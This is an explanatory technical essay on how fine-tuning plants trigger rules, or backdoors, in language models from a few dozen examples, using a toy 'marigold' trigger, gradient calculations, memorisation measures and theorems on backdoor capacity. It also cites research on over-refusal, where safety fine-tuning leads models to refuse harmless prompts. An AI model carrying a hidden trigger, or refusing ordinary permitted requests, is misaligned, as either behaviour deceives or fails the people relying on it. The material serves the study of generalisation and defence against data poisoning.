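# How fine-tuning learns a trigger rule from few examples, and what this shows about generalisation and memorisation

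## What a trigger rule is, and how to tell a learned rule from memorised examples

A trigger rule is a behaviour that a language model picks up in training and shows only when a certain cue is in the prompt. The cue, or trigger, can be a word, a phrase or something more abstract, such as a topic. In response, the model may give a fixed reply, switch languages or produce gibberish. Otherwise it behaves as it did before it learned the rule. Security researchers call these rules backdoors, because someone who can slip examples into the training data can plant one, and much of the experimental work comes from these researchers. Trigger rules are also useful for studying how language models learn. A few dozen examples can be enough to install one, which is odd for systems that otherwise train on billions of words, and the rules are simple enough to test whether a model learned a rule from the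 examples or stored the examples themselves.

### Training on prompts and replies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. To write, it picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text by raising the probability of the token that came next in the text. A model with only this training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany.

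Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on pairs of prompt and reply. It raises the probability that the model gives to each reply, or, what comes to the same thing, lowers the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$L(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

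The loss on a reply is about 20.7 (in natural logarithms) when the model assigns it a probability of one in a billion, and 0.01 when the probability is 99 per cent.

Developers often divide the sum by the number of reply tokens, as in the formula in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), and they leave the prompt's tokens out of it. The model still reads the prompt, but the loss does not measure how well it predicts the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that including prompt tokens in the loss wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to respond. This matters for trigger rules because fine-tuning with this loss does not directly train the model to recite the prompts, only to make the replies likely when it is given those prompts.

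Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) in small steps to reduce the loss. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each weight increased. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Fifty examples in batches of ten make five steps per epoch, so three epochs take fifteen steps.

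Many fine-tuning experiments leave the original weights alone. They use low-rank adapters, a method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 in *LoRA*, which freezes the existing model and trains a small set of added weights in each layer. Where the original has a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

with $B$ tall and narrow, $A$ short and wide, and $\gamma$ a constant. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original behaviour. The number of columns in $B$ is the rank. At rank 1 the adapter picks up a single direction in the layer's input and adds a single direction to its output. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, and a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192.

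*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, examines when adapters match ordinary fine-tuning. They matched it on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, but did worse once the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. According to the study, a rank-1 adapter across a whole 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million weights. Fifty examples with the same short reply should need far less than that capacity, so a trigger rule learned through an adapter is probably not an artifact of using one.

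### Fifty marigolds

Suppose we fine-tune a model on fifty prompts that all contain the word "marigold". They might ask when to sow marigold seed, whether marigold petals are safe to eat, or for a short poem about a marigold. The reply to every prompt is "The harbour is closed." This reply is deliberately unrelated to the prompts, so the original model would almost never give it. The aim is for the fine-tuned model to give this reply whenever "marigold" is in the prompt and to answer everything else normally. These fifty pairs of prompts and replies are trigger examples. The training set may also include contrast examples, which have ordinary replies and whose prompts lack the word or have a similar one in its place.

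There are at least five things the model could have learned from the fifty trigger examples.

The model could have stored a lookup table that ties each of the fifty prompts to the harbour reply and doesn't affect its response to a fifty-first. This is plausible. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points to image classifiers that reach over 90 per cent accuracy on their own training pictures when the labels are completely random. Random labels follow no rule, so the classifiers must have stored them.

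The model could have learned the exact word "marigold", as the designer intended. It could have learned a looser cue, such as the fragment "gold" or any similar spelling, in which case a question about golden retrievers would also get the harbour reply. It could have learned a concept, such as garden flowers. Then a question about tulips would get the harbour reply, but a question about the film *The Best Exotic Marigold Hotel* might not, even though it contains the trigger word. Or it could have learned to give the reply to every prompt, which would be correct on all fifty trigger examples if the model were trained on those alone.

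All five fit the trigger examples perfectly well, so a low training loss cannot tell them apart. Other prompts can.

| What the model learned | The 50 training prompts | New prompts with "marigold" | New prompts without it, on unrelated matters | Near-trigger prompts: similar spelling ("golden") | Near-trigger prompts: similar meaning ("tulip") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Harbour reply | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer |
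| Exact word | Harbour reply | Harbour reply | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer |
| Looser cue (the fragment "gold") | Harbour reply | Harbour reply | Ordinary answer | Harbour reply | Ordinary answer |
| Concept (garden flowers) | Harbour reply | Harbour reply, at least where the word means the flower | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer | Harbour reply |
| General habit | Harbour reply | Harbour reply | Harbour reply | Harbour reply | Harbour reply |

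The trigger rate is the share of new prompts containing "marigold" that get the harbour reply (called the attack success rate in security papers). Leakage is a harbour reply to any prompt without that word. Near-trigger prompts contain a cue that is similar but not identical to the trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used three such tests in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, where the model learned a harmless rule to switch from English to German after a trigger. They measured how often the model switched when the trigger was present, how often it stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English after a different trigger that looked similar. A good score on the last test is evidence that the model isn't responding to any text spelled roughly like the trigger. It doesn't show whether the model is responding to the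 trigger's meaning, because text that looks like the trigger may not mean anything similar.

A real model will not always match just one row. A trigger rate of 80 per cent with 5 per cent leakage could come from a mixture of the exact-word rule and the general habit. The choice of contrast examples also affects which rule the model is likely to learn. Ordinary ones penalise the general habit, and ones about golden retrievers or tulips penalise the looser cue and the concept. Only testing on new prompts can rule out a lookup table, because a table can always add an entry for another training example.

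A model generalises when it applies trained behaviour to prompts outside its training data. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, describe generalisation as knowledge of the process that generated the data, as opposed to knowledge of particular data points. They tested for it by training models on pairs of artificial words, with each word appearing in many pairs, and then testing them on pairs left out of training. A new prompt containing "marigold" is the same kind of test, because it puts a familiar word in a new context.

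But the looser cue, the concept and the general habit also carry over to new prompts, including ones where the designer didn't want the behaviour. A high trigger rate on new prompts is therefore evidence against the lookup table, but it doesn't show which of the other four candidates the model learned.

### Two definitions of memorisation

Most people would call the lookup table memorisation, but researchers have found the word hard to define. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in their survey *SoK*, use it roughly to mean learning with little generalisation, and concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorisation and generalisation. Experimenters need something they can measure, and they have mostly used one of two definitions.

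Memorisation more commonly means verbatim recall. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the model, always taking the most probable next token, produces it exactly when prompted with a $k$-token passage that directly precedes it in the training data. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. Researchers commonly use a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes.

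The model replies "The harbour is closed." word for word to each of the fifty marigold prompts, so by this definition all fifty replies are extractable, even though they are short. But the model gives the same reply to a fifty-first prompt it has never seen. Verbatim recall covers only the first column of the table, where all five rows are the same, so it can't distinguish between them.

Reproducing a sequence does not prove that a model memorised it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, use counting as an example. Many models can count from 1 to 1,000, and a model that can count does not need to have seen that exact sequence in training. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, use a looser standard that has the same weakness. They treat a token as memorised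 if it is the model's top guess given the text before it, and they acknowledge that this can also be seen as accuracy.

Feldman's definition asks what difference the example made. Train once with the example in the data and once without it, and compare how the two models do on that example:

$$m_i = q_i(S) - q_i(S_{-i}).$$

Here $m_i$ is the memorisation score of example $i$, $S$ is the training set, and $S_{-i}$ is the same set without that example. The term $q_i(S)$ is the probability that a model trained on $S$ answers the example's prompt with the example's own reply, and $q_i(S_{-i})$ is the same probability for a model trained on $S_{-i}$. Feldman defined the score for classifiers and suggests treating an example as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

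Suppose, using invented figures, that a model trained on all fifty marigold examples gives the harbour reply to prompt 17 with probability 0.99. We then repeat the training with only the other forty-nine, so that prompt 17 becomes a new prompt containing the trigger. If the model has learned the exact word, the probability might still be 0.98, giving a memorisation score of 0.01. If it has built a lookup table, prompt 17 is no longer in the table, so the probability drops to about zero and the score is about 0.99.

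Experiments on ordinary text show the same pattern. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied Feldman's definition to language models. For each text collection, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. They then compared the share of a document's tokens predicted correctly by models that had seen it with the share predicted correctly by models that had not. The difference was about 0.036 for stock-option notices written from a template, where little changed but the company and the figures, and 0.65 for an announcement in capital letters.

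Among the roughly 38,000 news documents that had near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39), whereas verbatim output increases with repetition. The correlation is moderate and the models had only about 112 million parameters, but the direction is as expected, because a model that is missing one copy can still learn from the others. The marigold examples are near-duplicates of this sort, built from a template that fixes one word of the prompt and the whole reply.

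Ghosh and colleagues found the same disagreement in a larger model, Mistral-7B, which they trained on an artificial language containing three strings of different frequency. The model memorised the most frequent string first when they measured memorisation by a recall threshold, but last when they compared the model trained with and without it. That string shared more structure with the rest of the data, so the model could predict it fairly well without training on it.

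So the two definitions classify the marigold case differently, and each is partly right. The model has memorised the reply string, because it learned the sentence in fine-tuning and would not give it if all fifty examples were removed. But it has not memorised the individual examples, since any forty-nine of them supply the same sentence and the same condition. From here on, "memorisation", in Feldman's sense, means a change in behaviour on one example that depends on that example having been in the training data, and "verbatim recall" means word-for-word reproduction.

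Retraining fifty times to get fifty scores takes a lot of compute, but the average score can be estimated without retraining. Feldman observes that the memorisation score, averaged over the examples and over possible training sets, equals the expected generalisation gap, which is accuracy on training examples minus accuracy on new ones from the same source. If a model gives the harbour reply to all fifty training prompts and to 96 per cent of new marigold prompts of the same kind, the average score should be around 0.04. Experimenters already measure the trigger rate, so they can also use it as a rough check on memorisation.

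A low average memorisation score can hide a single example with a high one. Suppose forty-nine of the prompts are about gardening and one is about the *Marigold Hotel* film. A model that learned the flower concept from the forty-nine might give the harbour reply to the film question only if that example was in the training set, in which case the example would have a high score. Most of Feldman's paper concerns cases like this, in which an example is the only one of its kind and the rest of the data doesn't help predict its label.

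## Why the likelihood gradient finds a shared rule quickly: a worked calculation

Five rules fit the fifty marigold examples equally well. Fine-tuning takes small steps down the gradient of the loss without comparing the rules, so the rule that forms first depends on how the gradients from separate examples add up. For a model with only a few weights, we can work this out with simple arithmetic. The model learns a condition and a reply that all the examples share within a few steps, and learns anything particular to one example more slowly.

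### The push on a single token

Before a language model assigns probabilities, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the correct next token is $v$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_v = -z_v + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The first term has derivative $-1$ with respect to $z_v$, and the second has derivative $p_v$. For any other token $k$ only the second term matters. So

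$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = -(1 - p_v), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq v).$$

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus that token's probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its probability.

A token with a probability of one in a thousand gets a push of 0.999. The push is 0.5 at 50 per cent and 0.01 at 99 per cent, so an improbable reply moves at nearly full speed until the model has mostly learned it, and then slows down. Because the push can't exceed 1, a reply that starts at one in a billion moves at almost the same speed as one that starts at one in a thousand. Scores are logarithmic, so the first reply starts about 21 below even odds and the second about 7 below, which means the first has only three times as far to go.

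The strong early push comes from using likelihood as the loss. Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, also derives the push for squared error, which has an extra factor of $p(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 0.09 per cent, squared error gives a push of about 0.0018, which is about 550 times weaker than the likelihood push. A model trained with squared error would therefore barely move towards a reply it almost never gives.

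### Only one token needs the trigger

The loss on a reply is a sum over its tokens, so each token contributes its own term to the gradient. Training uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the prompt and the correct reply so far, even if it would have written something else. This makes most of the harbour reply independent of the prompt.

Many ordinary answers start with "The", so the reply first differs from them at "harbour", and the model has to use something in the prompt to predict that token. It doesn't need the prompt for the rest of the reply, because "The harbour" predicts "is closed" as well as the word "marigold" does. No contrast example contains this opening, so training on them doesn't penalise a model for finishing the sentence whatever the prompt was. If someone gave the fine-tuned model a question about tax returns and forced its answer to begin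 with "The harbour is", it would probably continue with "closed".

So the model follows the trigger rule by making one decision, at the first token that an ordinary answer would not have. The tokens after it form a sentence that the model needs to learn only once.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) contains a related theorem about safety training. If a base model already continues a long enough opening consistently, the gradient of supervised fine-tuning stays concentrated on the early positions of the reply and changes the later predictions little. An arbitrary sentence about a harbour is a somewhat different case, because the base model does not particularly tend to predict "closed" and has to learn it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studies how models learn to refuse requests, restricts its analysis to the first token of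 the reply for similar reasons.

### Twenty triggered prompts and twenty ordinary ones

Now reduce the model to that one decision. Either it gives the trained token or it gives something else, and a single score $s$ sets the odds:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

Let the score for a prompt be

$$s = -7 + w_{\text{common}} + w_{\text{trigger}} + w_i.$$

The common weight counts towards every prompt's score, while the trigger weight counts only if the prompt contains the trigger. The private weight $w_i$ counts only for prompt $i$ and represents whatever is peculiar to its wording. All the weights start at zero, so every prompt starts with a score of $-7$, and the model gives the trained reply with probability $1/(1+e^7) = 0.00091$, or about one time in 1,100.

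The training set has 20 trigger examples and 20 contrast examples. Each step uses all 40, adds up their gradients and multiplies by 0.2.

In the first step, each trigger example pushes its weights up by $1 - 0.00091 = 0.99909$, and each contrast example pushes its weights down by 0.00091. The changes are

$$\Delta w_{\text{common}} = 0.2\,(20 \times 0.99909 - 20 \times 0.00091) = 3.993,$$

$$\Delta w_{\text{trigger}} = 0.2 \times 20 \times 0.99909 = 3.996,$$

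$$\Delta w_i = 0.2 \times 0.99909 = 0.200$$

for the private weight of each trigger example. The private weight of each contrast example falls by only 0.0002.

A new prompt with the trigger has the two shared weights but no trained private weight, so its score is now $-7 + 3.993 + 3.996 = 0.989$, a probability of 73 per cent. A prompt from the training set also has its private weight of 0.200, which raises the score to 1.189 and the probability to 77 per cent. A new prompt without the trigger has only the common weight, so its score is $-3.007$ and its probability is 4.7 per cent.

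After one step, the model gives the trained reply to most triggered prompts it has never seen, and its rate on the training prompts is only four points higher. This happens because twenty examples push each shared weight in the same direction, while only one example pushes each private weight. As a result, 40/41 of the rise in a training prompt's score comes from weights that a new triggered prompt also has.

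The leakage has the same cause. The trained reply was nearly as improbable on the contrast examples as it should be, so these examples produced almost no error and did little to hold down the common weight, which rose as much as the trigger weight.

In the second step, the trigger examples are at 76.7 per cent, and each has an error of 0.233 that pushes the common weight up. The contrast examples are at 4.7 per cent, and each has an error of 0.047 that pushes it down. The common weight still rises, by $0.2 \times 20 \times (0.233 - 0.047) = 0.745$, which takes leakage up to 9.4 per cent. By the third step, the error is 0.051 on the trigger examples and 0.094 on the contrast examples, so the common weight changes by $0.2 \times 20 \times (0.051 - 0.094) = -0.17$ and leakage starts to fall. The trigger weight keeps rising because no contrast example pushes on it.

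| Steps taken | New prompt with the trigger | Trigger example from training | New prompt without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 72.9% | 76.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 94.9% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 95.1% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 94.2% | 95.5% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 6.6% |

Without the contrast examples, the first step is almost the same, but the common weight and the trigger weight receive identical updates at every step and so stay equal. By the time a new triggered prompt reaches a score of $+7$, or a 99.9 per cent chance of the trained reply, each weight has risen by 7. An untriggered prompt then has a score of zero and gets the trained reply half the time. More training on the trigger examples alone makes this leakage worse, because nothing in them distinguishes the effects of the two weights.

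We can also use the toy model to calculate a memorisation score in Feldman's sense. If we leave out one trigger example and repeat the first step with the other nineteen, the omitted prompt reaches 64 per cent, compared with 77 per cent when it was in the training set, so its score is 0.12. Most of that difference comes from losing one example's share of the common and trigger pushes. The remaining examples soon make this up, and after two steps the score is below 0.01.

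With fewer examples, more of the learning goes into the private weights. With five trigger and five contrast examples at the same step size, it takes four steps to bring a new triggered prompt to 53 per cent, and by then the training prompts are at 69 per cent. Repeating a small set can substitute for a larger one, but each repetition also adds to the private weights, so the gap between seen and unseen prompts grows from 4 points to 17.

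### A different reply for every prompt

If we keep the same prompts but give each of the 20 triggered ones its own arbitrary reply, the model can learn only a lookup table from prompts to replies. Each reply needs its own set of weights, and for simplicity we treat each as a separate yes-or-no decision that starts at $-7$.

Each reply is right for only one example, which raises the weights for that reply. The other 19 triggered prompts and the 20 contrast prompts slightly lower the weights they share with it, because the reply is wrong for them. After one step, the common weight rises by $0.2\,(0.99909 - 39 \times 0.00091) = 0.193$, the trigger weight by $0.2\,(0.99909 - 19 \times 0.00091) = 0.196$ and the private weight by 0.200. The right reply's score therefore rises by 0.589, compared with 8.189 for the shared reply, and its probability rises from 0.09 to 0.16 per cent.

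The probability of the reply continues to rise slowly, reaching 1.6 per cent after five steps and 14 per cent after ten, and passing 50 per cent only at step 22. The shared weights help at first, but they also make the reply more likely on all the other triggered prompts, and the gradients from those prompts oppose this more strongly as the errors grow. After about fifteen steps the sum of the two shared weights stops rising, having covered roughly half of the 7-point distance. The private weight has to cover the rest, and it can't move by more than 0.2 per step. On its own it would need at least 35 steps to cover the full distance.

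On a new prompt with the trigger, each of the twenty replies has a probability of only about 3 per cent at step 22, because no private weight raises the probability of any particular one. If we leave a prompt out of the training set, its reply never appears in training, so the prompt's memorisation score at step 22 is about 0.5.

Ren ran an experiment with the same structure on real networks. The data were four objects, a box and a circle in each of two colours, each labelled with two binary digits. Ren trained a small network on each of the 256 possible label assignments, always from the same starting weights. The networks learned fastest when all four objects had the same label. They learned the eight assignments in which one digit stood for colour and the other for shape faster than the sixteen in which every object had its own label but the digits followed no such pattern. In Ren's account,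 an update on one example speeds up learning when it also raises confidence in the right answers to the others, and contradictory updates slow it down. The experiment used only four training examples and is far simpler than training a language model, but the order matches the calculation, with a constant reply learned fastest, then a rule built from shared parts, then a table.

### How one update changes the prediction on another prompt

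The toy model is a special case of a general formula. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. Let $x_u$ be the prompt in the update, $y_u$ its correct next token, $x_o$ the prompt on which we observe the effect, and $\pi$ the model's vector of token probabilities. For a step of size $\eta$,

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) = -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2).$$

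$G$ is the gap between what the model predicts and what the training example contains:

$$G(x_u, y_u) = \pi(\cdot \mid x_u) - e_{y_u},$$

where $e_{y_u}$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. This is the derivative from the start of the section, with one entry per token. It sets the size and direction of the push, and it shrinks as the model learns the example.

$K$ measures how far a push on one prompt carries over to the other. For each prompt, take the gradient of every token's score with respect to every weight in the network, and multiply the two sets of gradients together:

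$$K(x_o, x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\, \nabla_\theta z(x_u)^{\top}.$$

$K$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, is large when the scores on both prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. When the scores depend on different weights, $K$ is near zero and the update barely changes the score on the second prompt.

The matrix $A$ depends only on the observed prompt. It equals $I - \mathbf{1}\pi^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. It subtracts the average change in score, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities, from each token's change in score. Because probabilities must sum to one, a token's probability increases only if its score rises by more than this average.

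In the toy model, $K$ just counts the weights that two prompts have in common. A trigger example has three in common with itself, two with any other triggered prompt and one with an untriggered prompt. The first step's change in score for a new triggered prompt is then

$$0.2\,(20 \times 2 \times 0.99909 - 20 \times 1 \times 0.00091) = 7.989,$$

the same as before. For an untriggered prompt the 2 becomes a 1 and the change is 3.993.

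The formula is an approximation for small steps, and the toy model's first step is not small. If we apply the formula to the log-probability of the trained reply on a new triggered prompt, it predicts a rise of 7.98, which would make the probability 267 per cent. The toy figures are still correct because the model's scores are exactly linear in the weights, so we can add up the scores first and then convert them to probabilities. In a real network, neither the scores nor the log-probabilities are linear in the weights, and the formula is more reliable for identifying which prompts an update affects most than for predicting the size of the effect.

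For a reply with several tokens, Ren and Sutherland's method adds up the contributions from every position in the training reply, and $K$ compares whole contexts, meaning the prompt plus the reply so far. Two contexts that both end in "The harbour is" should be similar even when the prompts have nothing in common. This restates the earlier point about later tokens.

The method also predicts leakage in ordinary fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland hypothesise that this leakage causes some hallucinations, because a model trained to answer question B may use phrases or facts from that answer when it replies to question A.

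### What similarity looks like in real models

How far a trigger rule spreads to other prompts depends on $K$, which is unrealistically simple in the toy model because "marigold" and "tulip" are separate features. In a language model they surely overlap. Suppose a tulip prompt activates the trigger feature at half strength. After the first step its score is $-7 + 3.993 + 0.5 \times 3.996 = -1.009$, and the model gives the harbour reply to it 27 per cent of the time. After five steps this rises to 53 per cent, even though leakage on unrelated prompts has been falling since the third step. The contrast examples lower the common weight, but none of them activates the trigger feature, so they don't stop the trigger weight from raising the tulip prompt's score. Contrast examples about tulips would prevent this.

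Lu and colleagues measured this kind of overlap. They fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 requests that the model should refuse, then looked at harmless prompts that resemble those requests, such as "How to kill a python process". $K$ between the harmless prompts and the requests to be refused was high from the start and stayed roughly constant during training, and the models came to refuse more than 20 per cent of the harmless prompts. In their smallest model, the probability of refusing even a plain question about hurricanes reached about 10 per cent in the early and middle part of training. This result comes from one prompt in one model, but the toy model produces the same sort of early leakage.

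Their remedy is to train an intermediate layer, before fine-tuning, to move its representations of the two groups of prompts apart. They prove that this lowers a bound on $K$, under assumptions about how the later layers behave. Contrast examples instead leave the similarity unchanged and add opposing pushes.

Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured influence by experiment rather than from gradients. They fine-tuned Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) on one sentence at a time about invented entities and recorded how the loss changed on all the other sentences. Influence depended strongly on the words that two sentences shared and only weakly on what they meant. Training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" raised the probability of "A is bigger than C" no more than that of "C is bigger than A". Training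 on a sentence also changed the loss on unrelated sentences.

If this carries over to prompts and replies, a trigger word would be easy to install but harder to confine. A shared word would transfer the reply to new prompts very efficiently, but similar wording would also transfer it to some extent, and almost any other prompt would become slightly more likely to produce it. Matelsky and colleagues trained on statements rather than prompts and replies, and on only one at a time, so they did not test what happens when twenty examples share one word and differ in everything else.

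### Where the toy model could mislead

The most consequential assumption is that private features are weak. Each has strength 1, the same as the trigger, but a real prompt contains many words, and their combination may be far more distinctive than any one of them. If the private features have strength 4.5 instead, one example's private push becomes $0.2 \times 4.5^2 \times 0.99909 = 4.05$, where the strength is squared because it enters both the gradient and the score. After one step, the training prompts are at 99.4 per cent and new triggered prompts are still at 73 per cent. The training error is then almost zero, so the trigger weight barely changes any further. The trigger rate stalls at around 70 per cent, well short of what the shared features could have reached. A network with strong enough private features would memorise the training examples and stop learning, even with twenty examples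 of a simple rule.

The result also depends on the optimiser. Much fine-tuning uses Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. On its first step, Adam would move the common, trigger and private weights of a trigger example by the same amount, removing the shared weights' twenty-to-one advantage. A new triggered prompt would then get two-thirds of a training prompt's rise instead of 40/41. A real network doesn't keep one weight per feature, so it is hard to say how much of this effect would remain, but the toy model's speed depends a good deal on plain gradient descent.

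Its features are also fixed. A network can change its features during training, which changes $K$ in the formula. Ren assumes only that the ranking of similarities stays fairly stable, and found that it did for most of the training of a network on handwritten digits. Lu and colleagues found stable values of $K$, which suggests the same is true of language models, at least over a short fine-tuning run.

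Finally, the step size is arbitrary. At 0.02 instead of 0.2, the model would need about fourteen steps to reach 73 per cent on a new triggered prompt, so "one step" has no meaning outside the example. At any step size, though, the updates from agreeing examples add up on whatever the examples share.

### Counting bits

There is another way to argue that the rule should win, which ignores gradients and compares the lengths of descriptions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the problem of sending someone the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible, when the recipient already has the inputs. The sender first describes a model $p$, then uses it to encode the labels:

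$$J(p, D_N) = L(p) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D_N} -\log_2 p(y \mid x).$$

The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the number of examples $N$, and grows faster for a model that predicts badly. A complicated model has a larger first term, so it gives a lower total only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to make up the difference.

Naming one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes $\log_2 128{,}000$, or about 17 bits. The rule "if this token is in the prompt, start with that one" takes about 34 bits, 17 for the trigger and 17 for the first token of the reply, plus a little for the form of the rule. This total is the same for twenty examples or twenty thousand. A table of arbitrary replies needs 17 bits for each example, so twenty examples need 340 bits.

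The table and the rule are closer in length when all the replies are the same, as in the marigold case. The table then includes the reply only once, like the rule, plus a record of which prompts get it. With 20 triggered prompts among 40, there are about 138 billion possible selections, so specifying one takes 37 bits, compared with 17 for naming the trigger. With ten triggered and ten untriggered prompts, it takes 17.5 bits, about the same as naming the trigger. With five of each, it takes only 8 bits, so the table is the shorter description. Marty and colleagues likewise note that a learner with very little data may memorise the few points it has, or rely on a simple but misleading feature.

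Without contrast examples, neither is the shortest description. "Always give this reply" fits the trigger examples perfectly and needs no condition, so it saves the 17 bits for the trigger. A condition is worth the extra bits only when some prompts fail to meet it, so contrast examples have the same role in the bit count as in the gradient calculation.

These bit counts are rough. A model that already has a strong feature for garden flowers may need far fewer than 17 bits to pick out "marigold", and Marty and colleagues point out that the number of bits needed to describe a model depends on what the learning algorithm already contains. They tested their theory on image classifiers that could use a digit's shape, its colour or a watermark from a bank of random patterns. They found that as the training data grew, the networks switched from one feature to another much as an ideal compressor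 would. Using the watermarks meant memorising the patterns, so that option took many bits to describe, as a lookup table would.

An ideal compressor picks the shortest description available, but gradient descent goes downhill from a particular set of weights and can miss that description. Suppose, in the toy model, that the trained reply depends on whether the prompt has an even number of words. This rule is very short to state, but the model has no feature for it. The gradients from different examples therefore have no shared weight to add up on, and the model learns through private weights instead of reaching the rule. Nor can we settle the matter by computing the shortest description, because, as Ren notes, its exact length, called Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable.

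Grammar provides an example from real language models. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) discusses an earlier argument that transformers, the networks behind current language models, tend to learn rules based on sentence structure over rules based on word order because the structural rule is simpler. This argument does not explain why models learn the structural rule after the word-order rule, or why only some training runs learn it. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree*, the characteristics of the training data determine which rule a model favours.

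## What has been proved about adding a trigger rule to a classifier

The toy model had a weight reserved for the trigger, which guaranteed that it could represent the trigger rule. Learning theorists have studied when a model can represent such a rule, and how much the rule interferes with everything else the model does. Most of their theorems concern classifiers that give each input one of two labels. In this setting, the trigger is a change to the input, and one of the labels corresponds to the trained reply.

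### Room for an extra rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, consider a learner that chooses from a fixed set of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, one of which, $h^*$, labels every input correctly. An attacker takes inputs that should get one label, adds the trigger, gives them the other label and mixes them into the training set. The learner then picks any classifier that matches every label in that set, including the attacker's.

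Whether this installs the trigger rule depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorisation capacity. Informally, this is the number of extra groups of inputs that the learner could label in any way at all without changing its answers on ordinary data. Formally, it is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$, with no overlap, such that for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k \in \{-1, +1\}$ some classifier $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

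$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. Manoj and Blum prove that a trigger rule is possible if this number, counted over the sets of inputs that the allowed triggers can produce, is at least one. If it is zero, no number of trigger examples will install the rule and leave ordinary accuracy intact. A capacity of $k$ leaves room for $k$ triggers at once, each with its own label.

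A small case shows where the room comes from. Let each input be a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$. Ordinary inputs have $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1$ between 1 and 3 or between −3 and −1, and the correct label is the sign of $x_1$. The trigger adds 1 to $x_2$, which we can think of as a count of the word "marigold". The classifier

$$\hat{h}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x_1 + 6x_2)$$

gives every ordinary input its correct label, because the second term is zero. With the trigger, the score lies between 3 and 9, so the label is always $+1$. Replacing 6 with −6 makes it always $-1$. In general, if ordinary data occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least $d - s$.

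Suppose instead that the ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 3, with the same correct labels, and that triggered inputs must stay inside the disc. The learner may use any straight boundary through the centre. Turning the boundary by 10 degrees mislabels two wedges, which together hold $20/360$, or 5.6 per cent, of ordinary inputs. A smaller turn mislabels fewer inputs but always some, so only the original boundary gets all the ordinary inputs right, and the capacity is zero. Manoj and Blum prove the same for convex regions in any number of dimensions, provided that ordinary inputs occur in every part of the region.

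A more flexible learner can have capacity for a trigger rule even when ordinary data cover the whole input space. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the correct label changes $s$ times along the line, and the learner may use functions that change up to $d$ times. Giving one isolated point the opposite label adds two changes, so the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. Relabelling a single point does not reduce accuracy on ordinary data, because the point has probability zero.

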